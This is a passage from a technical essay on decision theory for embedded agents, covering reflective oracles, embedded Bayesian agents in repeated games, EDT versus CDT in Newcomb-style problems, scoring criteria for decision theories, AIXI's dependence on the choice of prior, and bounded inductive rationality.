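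According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all the agents in a repeated game satisfy this condition and always choose the best reply to their beliefs, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The condition is hard to meet because the agents' policies depend on their beliefs about each other. In the coin game, suppose each player assumes that the other always shows heads or always shows tails. Both show heads in the first round, so each expects the other to show heads again. The first player wants to match and shows heads, while the second wants to differ and shows tails. The first player has now seen heads followed by tails, which neither of the first player's two hypotheses allowed.

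If we add "heads, then tails" to the first player's hypotheses and the first player thinks it likely enough, they will show tails in the second round, and the second player's hypotheses will fail instead. Extending the second player's hypotheses may in turn change how the second player plays. AIXI has the same problem, because none of the environments it considers can contain another AIXI.

### Reflective oracles

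One way to end the loop is to use an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. An oracle for ordinary programs can't answer questions about programs that consult it, so those questions would require a second oracle, and so on. A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy by answering questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Given such a program and a number q, it reports whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than q.

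A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 more than half the time, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability of returning 1 exactly equals the threshold in the query, which is one half here. If it answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, so the oracle's answers are consistent with its rules.

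An agent that consults a reflective oracle can have hypotheses about other agents that consult the same oracle. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist, and the following year Jan Leike and colleagues used them to construct agents like AIXI whose hypotheses include environments that contain the other agents. These agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. No computer could run the oracle, though some reflective oracles have approximations that eventually settle on the right values. The oracle is still acceptable in a definition, as UDT's proof search is.

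However, the choice of oracle can determine which of several equilibria the agents reach. Suppose two programs each query the oracle about whether the other will return 1 more than half the time, and return 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle's answers are correct if it answers yes to both, since both programs then return 1, but they are also correct if it answers no to both, since both then return 0. A definition that relies on a reflective oracle has to specify which oracle it uses, because the description of the agents doesn't always determine what they do.

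### Beliefs about universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues give each agent beliefs about whole "universes". A universe assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions as well as to its observations, including its rewards. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about the environment only when it observes something, but an embedded Bayesian agent also updates them when it acts. If the agent thinks another agent may be its copy, its own action is evidence about what the other will do.

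Let h be the history so far, a an action and e the next observation. The agent predicts e by averaging over universes λ:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) λ(e | h, a).

w(λ | h, a) is the probability the agent assigns to universe λ given both the history h and the action a. An embedded best response is a policy with the highest expected total reward under these predictions, where later rewards count for less.

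The agent's predictions are defined only if it gives every action a positive probability after every history. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "grain of uncertainty" and note that an agent satisfies this condition if it considers a universe in which everything, including its own actions, is uniformly random. This prevents division by zero, but the agent's estimates for actions it is almost sure not to take can still mislead it, as in the cosmic ray example.

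The agent's predictions of its own actions can also simplify planning. One version of the agent compares only its next actions and assumes that it will later act as it predicts, so it does not have to work out the best sequence of future actions. As it learns that it keeps choosing its actions this way, it comes to predict that it will continue to do so.

### Learning that the other agent is a copy

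Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. The agents don't know that they are identical. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being its copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior.

Suppose the agent currently assigns probability β to facing a copy of itself, and an independent opponent would cooperate with probability p. Cooperating has an expected value of 2[β + (1 − β)p], and defecting has an expected value of 1 + 2(1 − β)p. Cooperating is therefore better by 2β − 1, so the agent cooperates once β is above 0.5.

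If α is below 0.5, both agents start by defecting. But every round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. After k rounds of mutual defection,

β = α / [α + (1 − α)m],

where m is the prior probability that a policy would defect in all k rounds against an opponent that also defects. Suppose m is 0.5 after one round and 0.25 after two, and never falls below 0.2, because the agents give that much weight to policies that would defect forever.

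| Rounds of mutual defection | β if α = 0.25 | β if α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| No limit | Agents already cooperate | Approaches 0.47 |

With α = 0.25, the agents cooperate from the third round onward and each gets 2 per round. With α = 0.15, they defect forever and each gets 1 per round, even though they are still identical to each other. The threshold between the two outcomes in this example is α = 1/6.

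Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a good reason to take the possibility of copies seriously, especially when companies run many instances of the same model. But the argument makes cooperation depend on the prior, just as paying in counterfactual mugging does.

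### Embedded equilibria and convergence

Both outcomes in this example approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs assign the correct probabilities to everything that actually happens. In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, the probabilities may be off by up to ε.

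The main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which agents see all past actions and know their own payoffs. It assumes that every agent follows an embedded best response and has beliefs that contain both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. Under these conditions, for any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. If agents see only part of what happens, they converge to a weaker equilibrium that allows correlations between their private histories.

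To meet the grain-of-truth condition, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes that contain the agent. They also construct an alternative, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can consult it. An ordinary prior over computable universes wouldn't meet the condition. They cite a 2025 result by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter that an agent planning with such a prior falls outside its own hypotheses and fails to learn from some sequences of actions and observations.

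The theorem guarantees accurate predictions of what happens, but not of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For example, when agents must also learn their rewards, an agent may believe that any change to its policy would be catastrophic. It then never tests that belief, and may keep a poor policy forever even though it correctly predicts everything it observes.

In the stricter embedded equilibrium described earlier, agents evaluate counterfactuals, including actions that have no chance of occurring in actual play, using a shared list of permitted universes with a probability for each. Meulemans and colleagues call this a "common knowledge" equilibrium rather than the usual "objective" one, because any method of evaluating counterfactuals involves assumptions. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but the reverse isn't true, and agents must meet further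 conditions to converge to the stricter kind.

### Whether the definition assumes evidential decision theory

Embedded Bayesian agents follow evidential decision theory by design, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge. A version that followed causal decision theory would use the same universes but replace w(λ | h, a) with w(λ | h), so that the agent's own action would not change its beliefs about the other agents. It would always defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The grain-of-truth condition helps agents form accurate beliefs about each other, but it doesn't determine which of these weights they should use to choose an action.

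Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing EDT. It allows agents to cooperate where CDT doesn't, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent interventions. The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks that defecting against a copy is rational. The second makes EDT convenient for describing these systems but doesn't show that its recommendations are correct. Meulemans and colleagues set functional decision theory aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

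An embedded Bayesian agent would therefore make EDT's mistakes. Like other EDT agents, it would pay in the case of the company scandal and refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Meulemans and colleagues write that their agents act "as if their actions decide which universe they live in", which is close to what David Lewis meant by managing the news.

In Slepnev's game, two embedded agents that were each sure of facing a copy would consider only outcomes where both write the same number, so both would write 5. The same agent would still write 1 against the human who is certain to write 9.

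## How to tell whether a definition is right

Meulemans and colleagues preferred EDT partly because it allows their agents to cooperate, and agents that cooperate earn more. Many people would choose a decision theory on these grounds. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that since all the theories are meant to maximise expected utility, we should adopt whichever does so most effectively. He has FDT compete against the other theories in an evolutionary environment. But such a contest needs a rule for deciding which theory has done well, and choosing that rule is almost as hard as choosing the theory.

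### Three scores for one problem

There are at least three reasonable ways to score decisions in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is right 90% of the time. We could compare the average payoffs of agents who take one box and agents who take both, compare the two acts while holding the contents of the boxes fixed, or compare what an engineer would gain by installing one rule or the other before the prediction.

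| Measure | Takes one box | Takes both boxes | Theory favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff of agents of each type | $900,000 | $101,000 | EDT |
| Payoff of the act if the box is full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | CDT |
| Payoff of the act if the box is empty | $0 | $1,000 | CDT |
| Installed rule, if the predictor reads it | $900,000 | $101,000 | Policy selection |
| Installed rule, if the predictor uses only the agent's age and half the boxes are full | $500,000 | $501,000 | CDT |

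The first measure is EDT's own calculation, because averaging over the agents that take one box is the same as conditioning on taking one box. The second is CDT's own calculation. The third gives the same figures as the first when the predictor reads the rule, but it does so because installing the rule causes the forecast.

These two measures give different results in the case of the company scandal. Payers do better on average among agents that received the researcher's message, but refusers do better on average among all agents. We can't tell from the utilities alone which theory did better, because everyone agrees about the utilities but disagrees about which agents to average over.

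The researcher Caspar Oesterheld concludes that there is no agreed metric for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem. He thinks agreeing on a metric is probably as hard as agreeing on a theory, since it is fairly easy to match plausible metrics with plausible theories. The table supports this view. An engineer has a practical reason to use the third measure, but that reason comes from the engineer's position, not from a neutral standard of rationality.

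DiGiovanni and Clifton, two AI safety researchers, argue in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that "winning" offers little guidance more generally. Judging a decision rule by whether its results approach the best possible over many attempts works for slot machines, but some decisions can't be repeated, and often we can observe only proxies for the outcomes we care about. A rule's past success is a reason to trust it only if whatever made it work is still present. For example, gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters but a poor guide to the stock market. A record of past success can't establish that this condition holds without assuming that such records are reliable.

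They conclude that we also need principles, such as Occam's razor (which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses), that we accept for reasons other than their results. Most of their examples concern beliefs, but the argument also applies to the arrow in P(a → o), because no record of payoffs shows what an agent that took both boxes would have received if it had taken one.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

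The best-known appeal to winning gets its name from a paper by David Lewis, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). People who take one box taunt those who take both by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Lewis, who would take both, replies that the predictor "pre-rewarded" people it expected to be irrational. He chose "pre-rewarded" to avoid suggesting that their irrationality caused the reward.

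Lewis hoped to show that both sides should accept this reply. If a predictor could enrich the agents that any given theory of rationality calls irrational, then an evidentialist would also have to admit that being rich doesn't prove an agent chose rationally. So he imagined a predictor that leaves the million only for agents it expects to do what EDT forbids.

This problem is impossible because every verdict EDT could give leads to a contradiction. Suppose EDT forbids taking both boxes. The million then goes to agents that take both, so taking both is good evidence of a million and EDT recommends it. If EDT forbids taking one box, it recommends taking one by the same reasoning. If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million, and EDT then recommends both boxes for the extra $1,000. Lewis therefore called the dispute a standoff, in which evidentialists can consistently say that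 the riches prove something and causal theorists can consistently deny it.

The blog post *Poor one-boxers* tries to come closer to the reversed problem with an endless row of copies. Each copy receives either $100 or $1,000 and then faces Newcomb's problem, and its choice affects what the next copy receives.

*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson, 2024) presents a case more damaging to evidentialists, a game in which EDT's followers predictably earn less than the followers of one version of CDT. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces either "Up" or "Down". A demon can't see the coin, but it has predicted the player's whole strategy almost perfectly. After the announcement, the demon guesses how the coin landed and earns 1 if it is right. The player receives the following amounts.

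| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Every theory recommends Up after heads, and they differ only after tails. If the demon expects the player to announce Up whatever the coin shows, it learns nothing from hearing Up and guesses at random. It also guesses at random if it unexpectedly hears Down. The average payoffs are then 34 for Up and 22 for Down. If the demon instead expects Down after tails, it takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, so the payoffs are 40 for Up and 44 for Down.

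An EDT player compares the payoffs it gets when the demon predicts it correctly, which are 34 for Up and 44 for Down, so it announces Down after tails. It gets 40 after heads, so it averages 42 per game. A causal theory by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in effect adds up the payoffs under both forecasts, giving 34 + 40 = 74 for Up and 22 + 44 = 66 for Down. Gallow's player always announces Up, so the demon always guesses at random, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

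Ian Wells had earlier constructed a different game in which EDT players do worse than CDT players, because they pay at the first step to restrict their own choices at the second. Arif Ahmed objected that the comparison was unfair, since players with different theories have different expectations about what they will do later. Weatherson replies that the two types also have different expectations in Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent expects a full box and a CDT agent expects an empty one. In Weatherson's own game, every player who sees tails has the same beliefs about what they would have done after heads, so Ahmed's objection doesn't apply.

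Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is correct. If we replace the prize of 400 with x, Gallow's player averages (108 + x)/4, which is less than 42 when x is below 60. But x matters only after heads, when the theories agree. Which theory's player ends up richer on average therefore depends on a number that is irrelevant to the choice the theories disagree about. This is a serious problem for an evidentialist who uses the riches argument against CDT.

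A player that selects its policy before the toss considers x, and it gets the higher average either way. Weatherson grants that theories of this kind may be able to use the riches argument consistently. But the argument doesn't independently support them, because its measure of a theory is the value of adopting that theory in advance, which policy selection already maximises.

### Problems that reward only behaviour

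Sometimes an agent does badly for reasons unrelated to how well it chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that functional decision theory (FDT) does at least as well as rival theories in "fair" problems. In such a problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does and would do in it.

To state the second condition formally, we can treat a decision problem as a function P that takes an agent's program and returns its payoff. The problem is fair if, for any two programs A and B,

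A(x) = B(x) for every observation x implies P(A) = P(B).

A predictor could read each agent's code and give $1,000,000 to every agent except those that use EDT. An EDT agent would get nothing, while a program that gives the same responses from a fixed list would get the million. The two programs behave identically but receive different payoffs, so the problem is unfair, and EDT's poor result doesn't count against it. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is fair because every program that takes one box gets the million. Neal's version, in which the predictor uses age or grades, is unfair because two agents can both take one box and receive different payoffs.

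However, a problem can pass the test and still be designed to penalize one theory. Let T be any theory that gives a definite answer when an agent must press one of two buttons. A machine calculates which button an agent following T would press in this very problem. It pays $1 to anyone who presses that button and $2 to anyone who presses the other. The payment depends only on which button is pressed, so the problem is fair, but an agent that follows T gets $1 and an agent that presses the other button gets $2. Therefore, no theory can do best in every fair problem.

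T's followers could not have won the $2 by choosing differently, because the machine runs the same calculation as they do, and whichever button T selects is the one that pays less. An outsider does better only because it can use the result of T's calculation without being bound by it. If T is the version of UDT that searches for proofs, we can give the agent an extra true axiom that states what each button pays. The agent then presses the button that pays more, while the machine still simulates the search without the axiom. The same method works for any problem that we can prove is fair. However, the axiom already contains the information that the search was supposed to find, so the method doesn't tell us how to identify the best action.

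Causal theorists also have reason to reject this notion of fairness. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to "depend on" the agent's behaviour. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT. The formal test avoids the phrase "depend on" by comparing different programs, each with its own forecast. The contents of the box then vary with the program, whereas a causal theorist holds them fixed when judging an act. The test works well for excluding predictors that penalise a particular decision theory, but it doesn't provide a neutral set of problems on which to compare CDT with its rivals.

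### The agent's theory as a cause

Sjölander (2026) takes a different approach in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He complains that philosophers declare one decision theory better than another without specifying a measure of performance. He proposes asking which theory would produce the highest average utility if a policy-maker promoted it throughout a population, perhaps through education.

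In his model, each person is one combination of background factors. The variable D is the person's decision theory and M is their beliefs. Together with the background factors, these determine the act. The score of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if an intervention set everyone's D to d.

Sjölander also defines a "personal decision theory", which tells people to maximise their own utility instead of the average effect in their population. Suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for 40%, with a good result worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. Under his version of CDT, everyone smokes and the average is 0.6, but under personal decision theory only the 60% smoke and everyone gets 1. He proves that personal decision theory has the highest possible score if the beliefs each theory uses are correct and the theory affects utility only through the act. Under these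 assumptions, CDT also scores at least as well as EDT.

The second assumption can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may react to the agent's theory. Let x be the small prize, z the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability of a "both boxes" forecast when the policy-maker switches the population from EDT to CDT. Everyone then gains x from the transparent box but loses zΔ on average from the opaque one, so CDT scores higher when

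Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor reads the theory and is right 90% of the time, Δ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and EDT's score is $799,000 higher. If the predictor uses only facts that the policy-maker doesn't change, Δ is zero and CDT's score is $1,000 higher.

This shows what people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may be imagining differently. Still, the measure is less neutral than Sjölander hopes. An evidentialist could score theories by the average utility of the people who already follow them. Suppose education influences both which theory people hold and what the predictor expects of them. EDT's followers might then average $900,000 and CDT's followers $101,000, even though converting everyone to CDT would leave the forecasts unchanged and make each convert $1,000 richer. Sjölander chose an intervention over a conditional average, and that choice already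 assumes CDT's answer to the policy-maker's decision. This seems reasonable for a policy-maker, but many causal theorists would add that a person standing in front of two boxes faces a different decision.

### A score over every computable environment

We could try to avoid arguments about particular problems by scoring an agent across all of them. The Legg-Hutter score, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, does this for agents that learn from rewards. For a policy π,

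Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν. V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of the policy in an environment, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w(ν) are the ones AIXI uses, which favour shorter programs, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Another policy could still do better in every environment we care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, since an agent that starts with knowledge of our world would drive better.

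Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones in the class of all computable environments, because every policy is Pareto optimal there. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this. If a rival policy dominated a policy π, the two would have to choose different actions after some history. But some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π does, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so it doesn't dominate π. The argument applies to any π, including a policy of doing nothing.

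The Legg-Hutter score ranks policies, but the ranking depends on the weights, which are based on program length. The length of a program depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it (roughly, the programming language). For pure prediction this choice matters little, since changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such bound holds for AIXI.

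They demonstrate this with a "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy π, there is an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. Some universal machine gives this environment most of the weight. If the agent considers it ten times as likely as the normal mixture of environments, deviating from π is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, because the agent gets nothing if the punishment is real. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.1. It never discovers that the punishment isn't real, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations until it deviates.

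For example, if π predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will also get only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half. An AIXI that uses one universal Turing machine can score almost as badly as possible on the version of the Legg-Hutter score defined by another. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine whose version of the score ranks that policy close to the top.

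Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We might require that the machine and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translation, but this excludes fewer machines than we might hope. If deviating from π is not worthwhile whenever π earns more than 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. We would also still have to choose the reference machine.

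Some guarantees don't depend on the machine. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves one for Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. In the long run, the value of its policy approaches that of the best policy. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, the reward it loses per step shrinks towards zero. But an agent can satisfy a long-run guarantee by falling into a trap, after which no policy can do well. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that such guarantees are good criteria by themselves.

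A definition that is given a complete description of the environment doesn't need a universal prior in an ordinary problem, since it can return the policy that does best there. The prior matters when the definition has to account for the agent's uncertainty, or when it uses probabilities from before an observation, as in counterfactual mugging. The Legg-Hutter score assumes that the agent is outside its environment, so it can't be used to choose between decision theories' answers to Newcomb's problem.

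### Whether there is a fact to find

If each measure favours its own theory, perhaps no theory is the right one. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a LessWrong post, compares arguments about decision theories to arguments about the best programming language, not the chemical structure of benzene. It lists eight things that "better theory" could mean. If a miracle overrode an agent's programming at the moment of choice, CDT's recommendation would give the better result in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast would no longer match the choice. If we ask which actual agents do better, the answer is those that follow EDT's recommendation. We could also ask which programmers produce more successful agents, or which beliefs about decision theory lead programmers to produce them. According to the post, once we have chosen one of these questions, nothing remains to debate.

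One commenter replied with a different comparison to chemistry. Before people knew about elements and molecules, they had several ways of classifying materials, each useful for some purposes, and might have concluded that none was best. But modern chemistry was far more accurate and useful than all of them. The commenter thought that probability theory and Nash equilibrium were similar advances, and saw recent work on UDT and reflective oracles as a sign of more to come. Another commenter pointed out that computer scientists don't look for the one true model of computation, but can still prove some models more powerful than others. A third answered that the comparison with chemistry works only if the aim is to build useful agents, and that calling one theory "straight up better" than another still requires a criterion.

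The post is persuasive about the single question of which theory is best, but it goes too far in claiming that nothing remains to be settled once the question is precise. Soares and Fallenstein want a target for people who build artificial agents, which is close to the question about programmers. Choosing that question doesn't specify the agent's prior, or what would be true if its program gave a different output. People who agree completely about the purpose can still make mistakes about these things and correct one another. DiGiovanni and Clifton similarly say we can reflect on which principles are most compelling without assuming that any of them is true independently of what we think.

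### Tests that still exclude something

One useful test is stability under reflection, meaning that an agent using the definition should not want to replace it. CDT fails this test when an agent using it expects predictors to read the agent's code. But stability alone is weak evidence that a definition is right, because an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior in favour of doing nothing also sees no reason to change.

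Another test is that the agent should never choose a course of action certain to leave it worse off than another it could have chosen. This rules out agents with incoherent preferences, but little else. DiGiovanni and Clifton explain that an agent that passes must behave as if it were maximising expected utility under some prior. The prior can be almost anything, and the agent doesn't have to calculate with it. Even an agent with imprecise probabilities can pass if it follows a suitable rule for choosing between plans.

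A definition should also give the right answer in cases simple enough that nobody disputes them. An agent following it should take ten dollars over five, and take the umbrella when that has the higher expected utility. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that people who judge actions by their consequences can use intuitive verdicts as a separate standard. Their view seems too strict for the simplest cases, where the intuition is itself a judgement about consequences. But in cases with predictors, people disagree about which consequences to count, so their intuitions are much weaker evidence.

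These tests can conflict. An agent following the policy it would want to keep on reflection takes the left-hand box even when it sees a live bomb there, which most people would call the wrong answer in a simple case. In counterfactual mugging, paying is a certain loss once the coin has landed tails, but refusing is the worse policy before the toss. Whether the agent avoids a sure loss therefore depends on whether we judge its choice before or after the toss. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention a view, which they credit to Hedden, that the agent at each moment is a separate decision-maker, so the later agent has no duty to avoid a loss that only the earlier one would count.

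Demski argues that an agent can avoid a guaranteed loss on bets by calculating its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones. If this is right, the second test can also conflict with the third, because such an agent refuses to cross the troll's bridge.

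## Assessing heuristics with and without a definition

Programmers need a way to tell good heuristics from bad ones. Soares and Fallenstein think this requires a definition of the best available action, and they argue by analogy with computer chess.

### Poe, Shannon and the game tree

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. As Soares and Fallenstein retell it, he compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the position, and even if the machine's own moves did, its opponent's would not. Poe concluded that only a thinking being could play. There was indeed a man hidden inside the Turk, but Poe was wrong that a machine could not play chess.

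In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal way for a machine to play chess. The machine draws a tree with a branch for each legal move, a branch for each reply, and so on until every line of play ends. It marks the final positions 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then works backwards. Each earlier position gets the highest value among the positions that can follow it if the machine is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. The tree accounts for the opponent's freedom, which Poe thought no mechanism could handle, by including a branch for every move the opponent could make.

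The full tree is far too large to build, so a practical program looks a few moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions where it stops, perhaps by counting pieces. Because we know the count is an estimate of the value the full tree would give, we can see when it will be misleading, such as when the program stops one move before losing its queen. Soares and Fallenstein say it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without these ideas.

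Still, people could tell good chess players from bad ones long before 1950 by seeing who won, and a programmer could compare two programs by having them play a thousand games. The game tree adds a reason to expect the better program to play well in positions that never came up in testing. Soares and Fallenstein want the same kind of reason to trust artificial agents.

The analogy is also weaker because chess already had agreed rules and an agreed way of scoring. Shannon could work out from the rules which moves were available, what each one led to and who had won, so he only had to combine these facts. In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT differ on what each choice leads to. A heuristic that always takes one box gets full marks under EDT and none under CDT, so its score depends on which theory we use.

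Even in chess, the best move depends on an assumption about the opponent. Suppose a move sets a trap that wins if the opponent overlooks it and loses otherwise. Its value in the tree is −1, the result if the opponent makes the best reply. Against a beginner who overlooks the trap 90% of the time, its expected value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is better than a safe draw. Chess programmers can usually ignore this, since a program that plays well against strong opponents also beats weak ones. But a general definition has to account for what other players expect, as Slepnev's game showed.

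### Choosing a program instead of an action

In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging programs instead of actions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, summarise the idea: a program has "bounded optimality" if it is the best in some set of programs with limited computing power. For a machine M and an environment E, we can write this as

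p\* = the program p in P(M) with the highest V(p, E),

where P(M) is the set of programs that M can run and V(p, E) is the expected utility of running p in that environment.

By this standard, a chess program that finds a decent move in time is better than one that would find the perfect move after its clock ran out. The standard also distinguishes between a program that makes the robot work out a grip on the door handle, which risks overheating the processor, and one that recalls the grip from memory, which doesn't.

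Bounded optimality moves the choice from the agent to its designer, who could install any of several programs, each of which would behave differently. The designer therefore doesn't have to suppose that a fixed program returns something other than its actual output. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the installed code, the designer should install a program that takes one box, and causal decision theorists can agree.

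Finding the best program is much harder than defining it. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a choice between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and an option that pays the 10^100th binary digit of π. Nobody can feasibly calculate that digit. Ordinary decision theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so it implies only that the agent should take the digit if it is 1 and the 0.6 otherwise. Most of us would take the 0.6, because the digit seems equally likely to be 0 or 1.

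Bounded optimality doesn't support the sensible answer, taking the 0.6, if the environment is just that one choice. If the digit is 1, the best program is a single line that takes the digit, which any machine could run, even though the designer can't know the digit is 1. Averaged over many such choices with different digits, that program earns only about 0.5, so taking the 0.6 is better. But then somebody has to decide which environments to include in the average.

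The original difficulty also returns if the environment contains a predictor of the designer. Suppose the predictor studies the designer's earlier work, forecasts which program they will install, and fills the opaque box according to that forecast before the designer writes any code. If the forecast is usually right, EDT recommends installing a program that takes one box, and CDT recommends installing one that takes both. The designer faces Newcomb's problem, and V(p, E) for a program they won't install is another counterfactual.

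Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that designers can run into these paradoxes. The danger seems small for human designers, whom nobody can predict very well, but larger if the designer is a program and other people have its code.

### A criterion for agents that learn

Oesterheld and colleagues propose judging how an agent learns over an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory works without specifying what reward the agent would have received from the other options.

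The agent also estimates its reward before each choice. It has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. A "boundedly rational inductive agent" must meet two requirements:

1. **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. If eₜ is the estimate and rₜ the reward in round t, the average of eₜ − rₜ must end up no higher than zero.
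2. **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its record, the total of rewards minus promises over the tests, falls without limit.

An agent can't meet the first requirement just by making very low estimates, because then it would have to accept any hypothesis whose slightly higher estimates were met.

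In one of their examples, the agent chooses in round t between the 2ᵗth binary digit of π and a guaranteed amount xₜ. Suppose the guaranteed amount alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent lacks the computing power to predict the digits better than chance. The agent could choose the digit every time and alternate between estimating its reward as 0 and as 1. Its estimates and rewards would both average 0.5, so it would meet the first requirement.

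We can add a hypothesis that recommends the certain amount and promises exactly xₜ. The reward always equals the promise, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.3 and 0.6 in the two kinds of round. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The digits average 0.5, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test and reaches about 10 after 1,000 tests. The agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either, or similar ones that promise 0.499 and so on.

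The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 when the certain amount is 0.3, and be at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. These minimums average 0.55, and because the agent can't overestimate, it must earn at least that much on average.

| Rule | Average when the certain amount is 0.3 | Average when it is 0.6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the digit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always take the certain amount | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
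| Take the digit only when the certain amount is 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Only the last rule earns enough, so the agent must follow it in nearly every round. By contrast, a hypothesis that promised 0.7 for the digit would lose about 0.2 per test. The agent may reject that hypothesis as long as it still tests it occasionally.

The promises are meant to prevent unfair comparisons. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses between 0.2 and 0.4, and sometimes between 0.6 and 0.9, and receives the number it picks. One rule always picks the highest number. Another picks the lowest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the highest. If the agent tests the first rule only on the low pair and the second only on the high pair, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. But if the first rule comes with a promise of 0.9 for the high pair, the agent has to test it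 there or raise its estimate.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can meet the criterion by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth and wins less often. Every hypothesis also receives small allowances that add up without limit, so it always gets another chance, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

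The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1 for it, so the agent would never test that hypothesis.

### An offer that makes regret unavoidable

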